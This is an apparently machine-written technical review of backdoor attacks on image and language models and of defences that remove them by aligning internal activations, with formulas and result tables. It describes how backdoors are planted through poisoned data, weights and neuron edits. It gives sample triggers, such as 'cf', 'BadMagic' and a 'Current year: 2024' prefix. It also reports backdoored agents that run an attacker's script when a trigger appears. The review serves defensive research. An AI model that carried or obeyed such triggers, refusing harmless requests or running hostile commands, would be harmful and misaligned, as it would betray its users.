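# Removing backdoors from trained models by aligning their internal activations, and what it costs in ordinary performance

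## What a backdoor is and what a defender can do after training

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a sentence form, a writing style or, for image models, a visual pattern. Without it, the model behaves normally. Some defences act before or during training, for instance by searching the data for poisoned examples. Others start from the finished model, which is often all that a user has. One family of these, called activation alignment, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The defender finds activations that look suspicious and changes the model to bring them closer to reference activations that the defender takes to be clean. "Alignment" here means matching one set of activations to another,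 not matching a model to human values.

For example, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, poisoned BERT, a language model that people download and then train further for their own tasks. Here the task was telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier's confidence that a review complaining of a lifeless film was positive was 0.10%. Inserting the meaningless letters "cf" before "lifeless" raised it to 100%.

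Let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, and let x + t be the same input with the trigger t inserted. A backdoored classifier f gives f(x) = y almost as often as a clean one would, but f(x + t) = y*, the label the attacker chose, whatever y is.

### How a backdoor gets in, and why ordinary tests miss it

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. In the standard method, which Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) describe in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, the attacker copies some training examples, inserts the trigger into each copy, changes the labels to the target class and adds the copies to the training set. The model then learns to link the trigger to the target class through ordinary training, because a word that always comes with the same label is easy to learn. Searching the data for the trigger does not always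 reveal the poisoned examples. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), 50 poisoned examples in a set of more than 67,000 were enough to make a sentiment model classify negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive 49% of the time. The trigger was the film's title, which appeared in none of the 50 examples.

The other route is through the weights, the trained parameters that people download and build on. Kurita and colleagues planted "cf" this way. Their backdoor survived the user's own training because "cf" rarely occurs in the user's data, and training barely changes a model's representation of a word that is missing from the data. Large language models give attackers more openings because their training has more stages. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining on bulk text, instruction tuning on example answers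 and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because test sets do not contain the trigger. When Kurita and colleagues knew the user's training data, their two new attacks produced classifiers that scored 92.3% and 93.1% on clean reviews, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned one. In both, the trigger flipped every negative review to positive. Scanning the file for malware doesn't help either because, as Microsoft explains, a backdoored model has learned a conditional instruction, and there is no malicious code to find.

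In autumn 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues studied backdoors in agents, models that act on a computer as well as write text. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, poisoned at a rate of 0.1%, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that issue shell commands. In the most effective version, the poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued this command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. Counting a single success in 32 attempts favours the attacker, but an agent in daily use does give an attacker many attempts. When the trigger was instead a rare string hidden in the text that the agent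 reads, the attack worked on only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models almost never issued the command on ordinary prompts, and their benchmark average after pretraining was 58.5%, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

An attacker with access to a model's weights can insert a backdoor without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can make a capable agent obey a trigger. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers chose neurons that rarely activate, that a change of date could serve as the trigger, and that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. AI agents that audit weights can spot such edits, but reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

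### The standard attacks

Researchers test defences on a small set of attacks, most of them named after the work that introduced them. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, sets fixed triggers for several of these attacks.

- BadNets, which began as an attack on image classifiers, uses a fixed token or pattern; the benchmark inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt.
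- HiddenKiller has no trigger word: the attacker paraphrases the text into a rare sentence form, which *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives as a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate ("when you watch it, the film bores you").
- VPI, short for virtual prompt injection, ties the behaviour to a topic, with "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt.
- Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt.
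- Composite attacks (CBA or CTBA) scatter several triggers through one prompt; the benchmark uses the three phrases "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" together.

An attacker wants a backdoored classifier to output a wrong label, but usually wants one of three behaviors from a model that writes text. In sentiment steering, the model's answer turns hostile or slanted. In targeted refusal, the model declines a harmless request. In jailbreaking, it complies with a harmful one.

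### The parts of a transformer

BERT and today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each token, at each layer, by a vector called its hidden state. Every layer updates the hidden states in two steps. Its attention heads, which run in parallel, bring in information from other tokens, and then its MLP layer processes each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

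hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. If "cf" appears in the middle of a review and the verdict comes at the end, some attention head has to carry the influence of "cf" to that final position, which is why several defences start with attention heads.

A head works with two vectors per token, a query q and a key k. The weight that token t gives to token s is

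α(t, s) = exp(qₜ · kₛ) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ · kᵤ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens u that t can draw on. The weights for one token therefore add up to 1, so a head that puts 0.9 on "cf" has 0.1 left for the rest of the review. The full table of weights is the head's attention map. In work on image networks the same term means something else, a map of how strongly each region of the picture activates a layer.

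Retraining all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation, so attackers and defenders often train a LoRA adapter instead. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a low-rank update. The model then runs with W₀ + BA, up to a scaling factor on BA. The adapter that Chapagain and colleagues trained for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had 20 million parameters, or 0.3% of the total.

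### What the defender has

After training, a defender may or may not have a few clean samples, a trusted reference model, access to the weights, or knowledge of the trigger. Methods differ mainly in which of these they require, and comparing their results means little unless those requirements are stated.

Aligning a model's activations requires access to its weights, since a defender who can only send prompts can neither read the activations nor change them. Clean samples are the easiest resource to get, and a hundred or so ordinary examples are often enough. A trusted reference model is harder to get. In practice it is older, smaller or less capable than the suspect model, since a defender who had a clean model with the same skills would have little reason to repair the suspect one. CleanGen, for example, uses a second model to replace suspicious tokens while the suspect model is generating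 text.

Knowledge of the trigger is the strongest of the four assumptions. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) assumes that someone has already identified the trigger, and presents its method, NEEDLE, as a complement to research that recovers triggers from backdoored models. The method in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not need this knowledge, but it starts to work only when a triggered input arrives, because it finds suspicious attention heads by how they react to that input.

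| Defence | Access to the model | Clean samples | Reference model | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | weights | yes | no | not needed |
| CleanGen | output during generation | no | yes | not needed |
| Jin and colleagues | weights, attention maps, gradients | a small number | no | unknown, but a triggered input must arrive |
| Chapagain and colleagues | weights | yes, with labels | no | known or reconstructed |
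| Kim and colleagues | weights | ordinary and harmful prompts | no | known |

### Measuring a defence

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 reviews, half of them negative, and a backdoored classifier labels 920 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester inserts the trigger "cf" into the 500 negative reviews, and the model classifies 490 of them as positive, so the ASR is 98%. After a defence, the model labels 900 of the 1,000 clean reviews correctly and classifies 60 of the 500 triggered reviews as positive. The ASR has fallen to 12% and clean accuracy to 90%.

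The best possible ASR is not always zero, because a model with no backdoor also makes mistakes. Kurita and colleagues' unpoisoned classifier misclassified 4.2% of the triggered negative reviews as positive. The lowest achievable ASR can be far higher in jailbreaking tests. Li and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 83% of harmful requests containing a trigger before any poisoning, and that BadNets raised this only to 90%. A defence that brought this model back to 83% would have removed the entire increase caused by the attack.

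ASR can also fall while the trigger still controls the label. Gradient ascent, an older defence, trains the model to do badly on poisoned examples. Chapagain and colleagues use the gradients to show why this can move triggered inputs from the target class to another wrong class, which lowers ASR without restoring the correct label. A low ASR also does not show that the removal will last, since a little further training may bring the backdoor back, as *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports for LoRA adapters.

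For models that write text, accuracy covers only part of their utility, which also includes the quality of answers and the refusal of harmful requests. Some researchers therefore measure how far a defence has changed the model's predictions as a whole. If p(v) is the probability that the model gave to the next token v before the defence and q(v) the probability afterwards, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

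KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.04, even though the model's first choice has not changed. Kim and colleagues average it over the tokens of responses to clean prompts. They compare the defended model with the backdoored one because the defender has no clean original. This is reasonable as long as the backdoored model behaves normally on clean prompts. The average does not measure whether a change made the model better or worse.

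### From fine-tuning and pruning to alignment

Clean fine-tuning, one of two simple defences used as baselines, trains the model further on a small set of ordinary examples to try to overwrite the backdoor. Li and colleagues made three passes over 100 instructions with their answers. The method often fails because training on examples without the trigger does little to change the weights that respond to it.

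Pruning deletes weights, neurons or attention heads that matter little for ordinary inputs, on the theory that the backdoor sits among them. When Li and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average ASR for targeted refusal fell from 84% to 27%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 11.9.

Neither baseline gives the suspicious part of the model anything to become. Alignment defences do, and most of them are variants of one formula:

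total loss = task loss + β × distance(suspicious activation, reference)

The task loss is the ordinary training error on clean examples, and β sets the weight of the distance term. When β is zero, the formula is clean fine-tuning. When β is very large, training may shrink the distance by making all activations alike, which would destroy both the backdoor and the model's ability to tell a good review from a bad one. Some methods depart from this template. Jin and colleagues first reduce the distance and then fine-tune. Kim and colleagues calculate a change to the weights that makes the unwanted component exactly zero, without any training.

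One of the four choices the formula leaves open is what the defender treats as suspicious. It may be an attention head, a whole hidden state or a single activation direction (a direction in hidden-state space along which a behaviour varies). A wrong choice leaves the backdoor in place and damages something useful.

The choice of reference carries a different risk, because aligning the model to a contaminated reference trains it to reproduce the backdoor. Jin and colleagues use the average attention map of the heads they judge safe as their reference. Chapagain and colleagues use the hidden state of the same sentence without the trigger, which gives a cleaner comparison but requires knowing the trigger.

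Squared distance between two activation vectors depends on their lengths and directions, while cosine distance depends only on their directions. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a squared distance of 5 but a cosine distance of 0. A cosine penalty on an activation would therefore miss a backdoor that worked by amplifying that activation.

Last, the defender needs a way to preserve or restore ordinary performance, because a suspicious head or hidden state usually contributes to it too. Chapagain and colleagues keep the task loss in the training objective throughout and add a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. Jin and colleagues repair the model afterwards on clean samples, using a low learning rate for the suspicious heads so that the repair does not bring back the backdoor. Kim and colleagues protect the ability to refuse harmful requests before they remove the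 backdoor, because they found that the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions for refusal.

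## Aligning a model with a cleaner copy of itself

Since defenders rarely have a clean model with the same skills to serve as the reference, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, made a cleaner, though not fully clean, reference out of the suspect model itself. Activation alignment as a backdoor defence largely starts with their method, NAD, which they designed for image classifiers. (Yige Li, the first author, later led the BackdoorLLM benchmark.)

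NAD adapts knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In NAD, the teacher only has to respond less to the trigger than the student does, and it doesn't have to be larger or more accurate.

### How Neural Attention Distillation works

The defender starts with a backdoored classifier and a small set of clean, labelled images. In the main experiments, these images made up 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The procedure has four steps.

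1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. This copy is the teacher.
2. Freeze the teacher's weights.
3. Train the original backdoored network, the student, on the same clean images, both to predict the correct labels and to produce attention maps that match the teacher's.
4. Keep the student and discard the teacher.

A layer of an image network outputs a stack of grids called channels, each of which responds to a different feature of the picture. If Fᵢ is the grid for channel i, the attention map is

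A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|^p

The map has one number for each place in the grid, and the number is large where the channels respond strongly. Raising p gives more weight to the strongest responses. Li and colleagues got their best overall results with p = 2.

For example, a layer might have two channels on a two-by-two grid, and the student might respond most strongly in the bottom right corner, where the attacker puts the trigger.

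| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, channel 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Student, channel 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Student's attention map (p = 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Student's map, normalised | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Teacher's map, normalised | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The bottom right entry of the student's map is 2² + 0² = 4. With p = 1 the map would be 1, 2, 2, 2, and the corner would no longer stand out. To normalise the map, NAD divides it by its length as a vector, here √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. The loss for layer l is the distance between the two normalised maps:

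L(l) = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

where T stands for the teacher and S for the student. In the example the maps differ by 0.6 in two corners, so the loss is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85. Doubling all the student's activations would leave this number unchanged. Like cosine distance, the loss therefore compares where the two networks respond and ignores how strongly they respond overall.

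The student's total loss adds up the layers:

total loss = classification error + β × Σₗ L(l)

The network in the experiments, a small residual network called WRN-16-1, has three groups of layers, and NAD compares the maps after each group.

Summing over channels matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues matched the raw activations of a BadNets model channel by channel, the attack still worked on 98.44% of triggered images, compared with 3.81% when they matched attention maps. They suggest that clean images barely activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, which leaves little to match in those channels. The summed map combines these channels with the ordinary ones and so still gives them a training signal. This can only be part of the explanation, because the derivative of F² is 2F, so a channel whose activation is zero on clean images gets no signal of its own through the map either.

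### What the original experiments found

Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks. BadNets and the Trojan attack add a small square to the image, Blend adds random noise to the whole image, and SIG adds a wave pattern. Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass, and the clean-label attack poisons images without changing their labels. The Refool tests used GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and the other five used CIFAR-10. They compared NAD with clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning (pruning followed by fine-tuning) and mode connectivity repair, which looks for a cleaner network along a path between two sets of weights.

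| Defence | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.04% | 83.50% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.00% | 80.50% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.36% | 80.61% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.59% | 79.81% |
| NAD | 7.22% | 80.83% |

NAD lowered accuracy by 2.66 points and fine-tuning by 2.89, so NAD's advantage was almost entirely in the ASR. Most of that advantage came from three attacks. After fine-tuning, the clean-label attack still worked on 75% of triggered images, the Trojan attack on 72% and Blend on 37%. NAD reduced these rates to 9%, 20% and 4%. On the clean-label attack, NAD even left a lower ASR than the 25% left by retraining on correctly labelled images that carried the attacker's own trigger.

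These results depend on β, which Li and colleagues set separately for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack cannot do that. They also suggest a rule that requires no triggered images, which is to raise β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. In their tests a larger β always lowered the ASR, but at a β of 50,000 the network lost more than 50% of its accuracy. A defender facing an unknown attack would probably not get the ASR as low as 7.22%.

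NAD also lowered the ASR more when it had more clean data. With 20% of the training set, it brought the mean ASR close to zero. With 1%, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 35.93% and accuracy fell by 4.69 points.

Li and colleagues also tried an attack meant to defeat NAD. They moved the BadNets square from the corner of the image to the centre, where the object usually is, so that the trigger would shift the attention map less. NAD still reduced the ASR to between 4% and 6% at four trigger intensities, while fine-tuning left it at 91% for the brightest square. This was a mild test, because the attack changed only the trigger's position and brightness and did not train the backdoor to survive distillation. Li and colleagues also adjusted β again for the defence, using 20,000 for the brightest square and 10,000 for the others.

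### Why a half-cleaned teacher can help, and when it fails

The teacher is the fine-tuned network, which may still respond to the trigger. It can nevertheless produce a cleaner student because distillation uses only clean images. Any remaining backdoor stays mostly inactive on these images, so the student has little chance to copy it. The student instead copies the effects of fine-tuning, which weakened the responses of the backdoor neurons and strengthened those of the ordinary neurons. Li and colleagues suggest that the squared maps amplify this change, so the student ends up with a weaker backdoor than its teacher.

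When the roles were swapped, with the unrepaired network as teacher and the fine-tuned one as student, the attack success rate (ASR) fell only slightly. It fell sharply when both teacher and student were fine-tuned networks. So an extra round of training is not enough, and the teacher has to be cleaner than the original network.

The defender can also train a teacher from scratch on the clean images, so that it has no backdoor. Such a teacher cut the mean ASR by more than 80% and did better than the fine-tuned teacher against the Trojan attack. But a network trained on 2,500 images is a poor classifier, and the student learns some of its mistakes. In one set of BadNets tests, five teachers of different sizes, all trained from scratch, scored between 61% and 65% on clean images. Their students had ASRs below 5% but scored only 75% to 79% on clean images, compared with 81% for a student with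 a fine-tuned teacher. Even with 20% of the data available, the teacher trained from scratch lowered the ASR by only 0.15 points more than the fine-tuned teacher did, and it reduced accuracy by 2.5 points more.

Too much distillation can weaken the repair. After 20 passes over the data, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. Repeating the whole procedure five times brought no improvement and sometimes raised the attack success rate by about two points. The remedy was to stop once clean accuracy levelled off, after about five passes.

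The bigger weakness is that NAD depends on the fine-tuning being effective. When distillation begins, the student is the backdoored network and the teacher is its fine-tuned copy. If fine-tuning has hardly changed the attention maps on clean images, the distance between the two networks' maps is close to zero from the start, and NAD amounts to little more than fine-tuning. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern and cites two later studies that found plain fine-tuning ineffective, one of which showed that it barely changed the size of the weights.

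Later tests support this. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested NAD and seven other defences on BackdoorBench, a benchmark for image classifiers. Against BadNets, both NAD and fine-tuning brought the ASR to 5% or less in all eleven training runs, but NAD lowered accuracy by 2.10 points and fine-tuning by 1.01. Against four other attacks, including Blend and Refool, only one of 69 runs with fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD reached that threshold. The threshold is strict, since a run that ends at 6% counts as a failure, but the three methods clearly failed against the same attacks. In another setup, with a different network and 5% clean data, BadNets still worked on 48% of triggered images after NAD and 37% after fine-tuning.

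Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen defences, including NAD, in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

A low ASR after NAD may also be weak evidence that other triggers fail. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the original triggers of four attacks worked on 8% to 10% of images after NAD, but alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 85%. Some of the alternative triggers' success may be because image networks, including clean ones, are vulnerable to specially crafted patterns.

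### Matching the relations between attention maps

NAD compares each of the student's maps only with the teacher's map at the same depth. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argued that this ignores how a network's maps change from one depth to the next. Their method, ARGD, keeps the fine-tuned teacher and treats each network's maps as the nodes of a graph. The student's loss adds three terms to the classification error.

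- The node loss is NAD's own loss, the distance between the student's and the teacher's maps at the same depth.
- The edge loss compares distances inside each network. If E(i, j) is the distance between maps i and j after resizing, the loss is the average of (E_T(i, j) − E_S(i, j))² over all pairs.
- The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map, including those at other depths, and uses learned weights to decide how much each pair counts.

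For one BadNets image, the distance between the teacher's first and second maps was 0.890, and the distance between its second and third was 0.873. These distances were 0.984 and 0.734 in a student trained with NAD, and 0.913 and 0.794 in a student trained with ARGD. Both ARGD distances were closer to the teacher's than the NAD distances were.

Xia and colleagues used the same six types of attack, the same small network and the same share of clean data as Li and colleagues. The two sets of ASRs, in per cent, look very different:

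| Attack | Fine-tuning (Li) | NAD (Li) | Fine-tuning (Xia) | NAD (Xia) | ARGD (Xia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 3.29 | 2.10 |
| Trojan | 71.76 | 19.63 | 3.57 | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Blend | 36.60 | 4.04 | 3.08 | 2.33 | 0.12 |
| Clean-label | 75.08 | 9.18 | 11.42 | 9.56 | 5.32 |
| SIG | 9.18 | 2.52 | 9.12 | 11.78 | 1.83 |
| Refool | 14.38 | 3.18 | 5.96 | 4.02 | 3.12 |
| Mean | 37.36 | 7.22 | 6.29 | 5.70 | 2.41 |

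ARGD had the lowest ASR on all six attacks, and its mean accuracy was 80.38%, against 79.04% for NAD. Most of the improvement came from the edge loss, which on its own cut the mean ASR from 5.70% to 3.03%. The gains are small in absolute terms. The largest reduction relative to NAD that Xia and colleagues report, 94.85%, was on Blend, where the ASR fell from 2.33% to 0.12%.

The more important result is that NAD's lead over fine-tuning was 30 points in the original experiments but only 0.6 points in Xia and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that they gave the fine-tuning baseline ten more passes over the data after the teacher's own training, so it had about as much training as NAD had in total. Their backdoors were also weaker. Before any defence, the clean-label attack worked on only 46% of triggered images, compared with 99% in the original experiments. Much of NAD's reported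 advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

The two groups also got different results when clean data was scarce. With 1% of the training set, Xia and colleagues found that NAD reduced the ASR to 6.38% but also cut accuracy from 81.66% to 64.06%, whereas Li and colleagues had found a much higher ASR and a much smaller loss of accuracy. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, ARGD kept accuracy at 76.57% with an ASR of 3.58%, so its extra terms help most when clean data is scarce.

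ARGD has had less independent testing than NAD. *NBA* (2024), another distillation defence for image networks, uses both as baselines, but the large comparisons by Dunnett and colleagues and Xu and colleagues include NAD but not ARGD.

### A small clean teacher for a large language model

Large language models make the choice of teacher harder, because a teacher produced by training only a LoRA adapter may be nearly as backdoored as the original. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, took the teacher from elsewhere. They assume that the defender can download a clean copy of BERT, which is small enough to fine-tune in full on clean examples of the task. That small model then guides the repair of a much larger poisoned one, such as Llama 3. The student trains only a LoRA adapter, with the loss

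α × classification error + β × KL divergence between the outputs + γ × ‖h_S − h_T‖²

where h_S and h_T are the final hidden states of the student and the teacher. BERT's hidden states are shorter vectors than Llama's, so the teacher gets an extra linear layer that brings them to the same length.

Training a LoRA adapter on clean film reviews left a rare-word trigger working on 99.78% of triggered inputs in Llama 3. Using the small teacher reduced this to 2.20% and lowered accuracy from 96.05% to 95.83%. Results were similar for the language models Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered against a full-sentence trigger ("I watched this 3D movie"). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

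| Student's loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error only | 99.89 | 90.21 | 83.06 |
| With matching of outputs | 84.27 | 91.20 | 68.54 |
| With matching of hidden states | 5.39 | 5.83 | 32.56 |
| All three terms | 9.13 | 10.89 | 10.89 |

Matching the hidden states accounted for nearly all of the effect, and in two of the three models it worked better without the output term. Matching the outputs alone did little. This is some of the clearest evidence that aligning internal activations can remove a backdoor when copying a teacher's answers does not.

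The method was weaker when the task had more classes. When the model had to sort news articles by topic, HiddenKiller's trigger, which is based on sentence form, still worked on 38% of triggered inputs in Llama 3 and 47% in Vicuna, down from about 95% in both. The separate sentence trigger still worked on 33% in Vicuna. Accuracy on this task fell by up to 2.8 points in Llama 3.

All these figures come from the method's developers, who compared it with pruning and with defences that filter or rewrite the input, but not with NAD or another form of distillation. Most of the tests were classification tasks, which BERT can do almost as well as a model many times its size. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 on writing summaries, where the ASR fell from 95.62% to 0.19%. A small teacher is less useful when the defender wants to preserve skills the teacher lacks, such as writing working code.

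### A poisoned model as its own teacher

Even an uncleaned teacher can be useful, because a backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. BCU, a defence for image networks that Dunnett and colleagues describe, already relied on this. Its teacher is the backdoored network itself, and its student is a copy with some weights reset to random values. The student relearns the task from the teacher's outputs on clean images.

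Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to masked diffusion models, a newer type of language model, in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made up entirely of masked positions, predicts all of them in parallel and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing one token after another.

Their method, UNMASK, freezes a copy of the poisoned model as the teacher and always gives it the prompt without the trigger. The student starts from the same weights and receives each prompt twice, once with the trigger and once without. If p_T and p_S are the predictions of the teacher and the student for the fully masked answer, x is the clean prompt and x + t is the prompt with the trigger, the loss is

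KL( p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x + t) ) + β × KL( p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x) )

summed over all positions in the answer. The first term trains the student to respond to a triggered prompt as the teacher responds to a clean one. The second keeps the student's behaviour on clean prompts where it was. Strictly speaking, this aligns the model's outputs and not its hidden activations, but the logic is NAD's with a better-matched reference. It also puts the trigger into the training data, which NAD never does. The repair used 512 prompts without answers, 600 training steps and a LoRA adapter, with β set to 1.

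Wang and colleagues tested 40 poisoned models, which they report in twelve groups. The mean attack success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Mean utility, which another language model scored from 1 to 5 by rating answers to clean prompts, moved from 3.57 to 3.56, but the change varied by group. Utility fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in the group where the attack made a model called Dream-7B insert the attacker's content into its answers, and rose from 3.88 to 4.14 in another group.

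The student can also inherit the teacher's faults. One poisoned model complied with 18% of harmful prompts even without the trigger, and the loss has no term to correct this.

All of this requires knowing the trigger, so UNMASK has to recover it first. It masks each token of a suspicious prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It then multiplies this change by m / (m + c), where c is the token's probability under the model given the rest of the prompt, and m is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. If m is 0.001, the factor is 0.002 for an ordinary word that the context makes likely (c = 0.5) and 0.91 for an out-of-place word (c = 0.0001). A trigger scores high because it controls the answer and does not fit its surroundings.

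UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and it identified the trigger token in more than 99% of cases on average. It detected the common word "function", which appears in 15% of ordinary coding instructions, as easily as a rare trigger. Longer triggers were sometimes harder to detect, because masking one word leaves the others in place. When the trigger was the phrase "beautiful butterfly gone" and the attack inserted content, UNMASK detected 61% of triggered prompts. If the trigger were a sentence structure or a writing style, there would be no single token to find.

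## Finding the parts of a language model that carry the backdoor

A defender with a cleaner teacher model can compare the whole suspect model with it, layer by layer. Without a teacher, the defender must first work out which parts of the model to change. Researchers have concentrated on attention heads and MLP layers. Several experiments suggest that the MLP layers store the link between the trigger and the behaviour, although a head that reacts strongly to the trigger is an obvious candidate.

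### Heads that fix on the trigger word

The case that attention heads carry backdoors began with BERT. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared backdoored and clean classifiers of film and product reviews. One example was a review that opens "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren". In one head of a backdoored model, the review's tokens attended most to "brilliant". With the trigger "entirely" in front, they attended most to "entirely", and the model's prediction changed from positive to negative. Lyu and colleagues call this shift "attention focus drifting".

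To count such heads, Lyu and colleagues first look for heads with a focus, where a large share of the tokens in a sentence give their highest weight to the same token. A head drifts if inserting the trigger moves this focus to the trigger. The table shows the share of backdoored and clean models that had at least one drifting head on the IMDB film reviews, grouped by what the head normally focuses on. The last column shows how much accuracy the backdoored models regained on triggered reviews when the researchers removed the drifting heads.

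| Normal focus of the head | Backdoored models | Clean models | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive or negative words | 79% | 10% | 2.17 points |
| Punctuation and special markers | 86% | 1% | 22.29 points |
| Other words | 81% | 18% | 6.04 points |

On average, about 26 of a backdoored model's 96 heads were drifting heads, and most of these were in the last three layers. Removing all of them raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 30.81 points. The attack had worked on 96.82% of these reviews, so about two thirds were still misclassified. Pruning more than a quarter of the heads may itself have caused some of those errors. The drifting heads clearly contribute to the backdoor, but the experiment does not show that the backdoor lies entirely in them.

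Drift is more convincing as a sign that a model has a backdoor at all. Lyu and colleagues built a detector that inserts 5,486 neutral words into clean sentences, one at a time, and keeps those that flip at least 90% of the model's verdicts. It also tries phrases made from the most promising words. If any candidate causes drift, the detector reports a backdoor. It classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly, although the search for words that flip verdicts probably accounts for much of that accuracy.

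### Guessing the heads from clean text

Lyu and colleagues needed the trigger to see which heads drift. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, found a way to guess the heads from clean text alone. They poisoned BERT with four rare words, including "cf" and "bb", and then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, as an unsuspecting user would. BERT's classifier bases its prediction on a special token at the start of the text, called the classification token. In five of the twelve heads in the last layer, more than 90% of this token's attention went to "bb".

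On clean text, most of these heads spread their attention almost evenly. Zhao, Xu and Yuan measure the spread by the variance of the weights:

variance = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens and aⱼ is the weight on token j. The variance is zero when all tokens get the same weight and 1/n when one token gets everything. For a text of 256 tokens the maximum is about 0.0039. One head in the last layer averaged more than 0.0035 on triggered reviews and less than 0.0005 on clean ones. It apparently had little to do until the trigger arrived.

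Their defence, PURE, uses this pattern in three steps.

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples and measure the variance of every head on clean text.
2. Remove the head with the lowest variance, then the next lowest, and stop when accuracy falls below 85%.
3. Remove the same heads from the original suspect model and fine-tune it with an added penalty on concentrated attention.

The penalty is the length of the attention vector, √(Σⱼ aⱼ²), which is 1 when a single token gets all the weight and 1/√n when n tokens share it equally. It is meant for heads that pruning misses. For instance, one head in the last layer attended to "bad" in a clean review and to "bb" in a triggered one. Its variance was high on clean text too, so PURE would not have pruned it.

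PURE prunes attention heads and penalizes concentrated attention. In a test where the attacker and the user had different film reviews, a BadNets backdoor worked on 83.18% of triggered inputs after ordinary fine-tuning and on 9.53% after PURE, while clean accuracy fell from 92.84% to 91.46%. The penalty alone lowered the backdoor's success rate almost as much, to 9.72%. Pruning alone left it at 34.91% on average, and results varied widely between runs. For this attack, finding the right heads to prune added almost nothing to the effect of the penalty.

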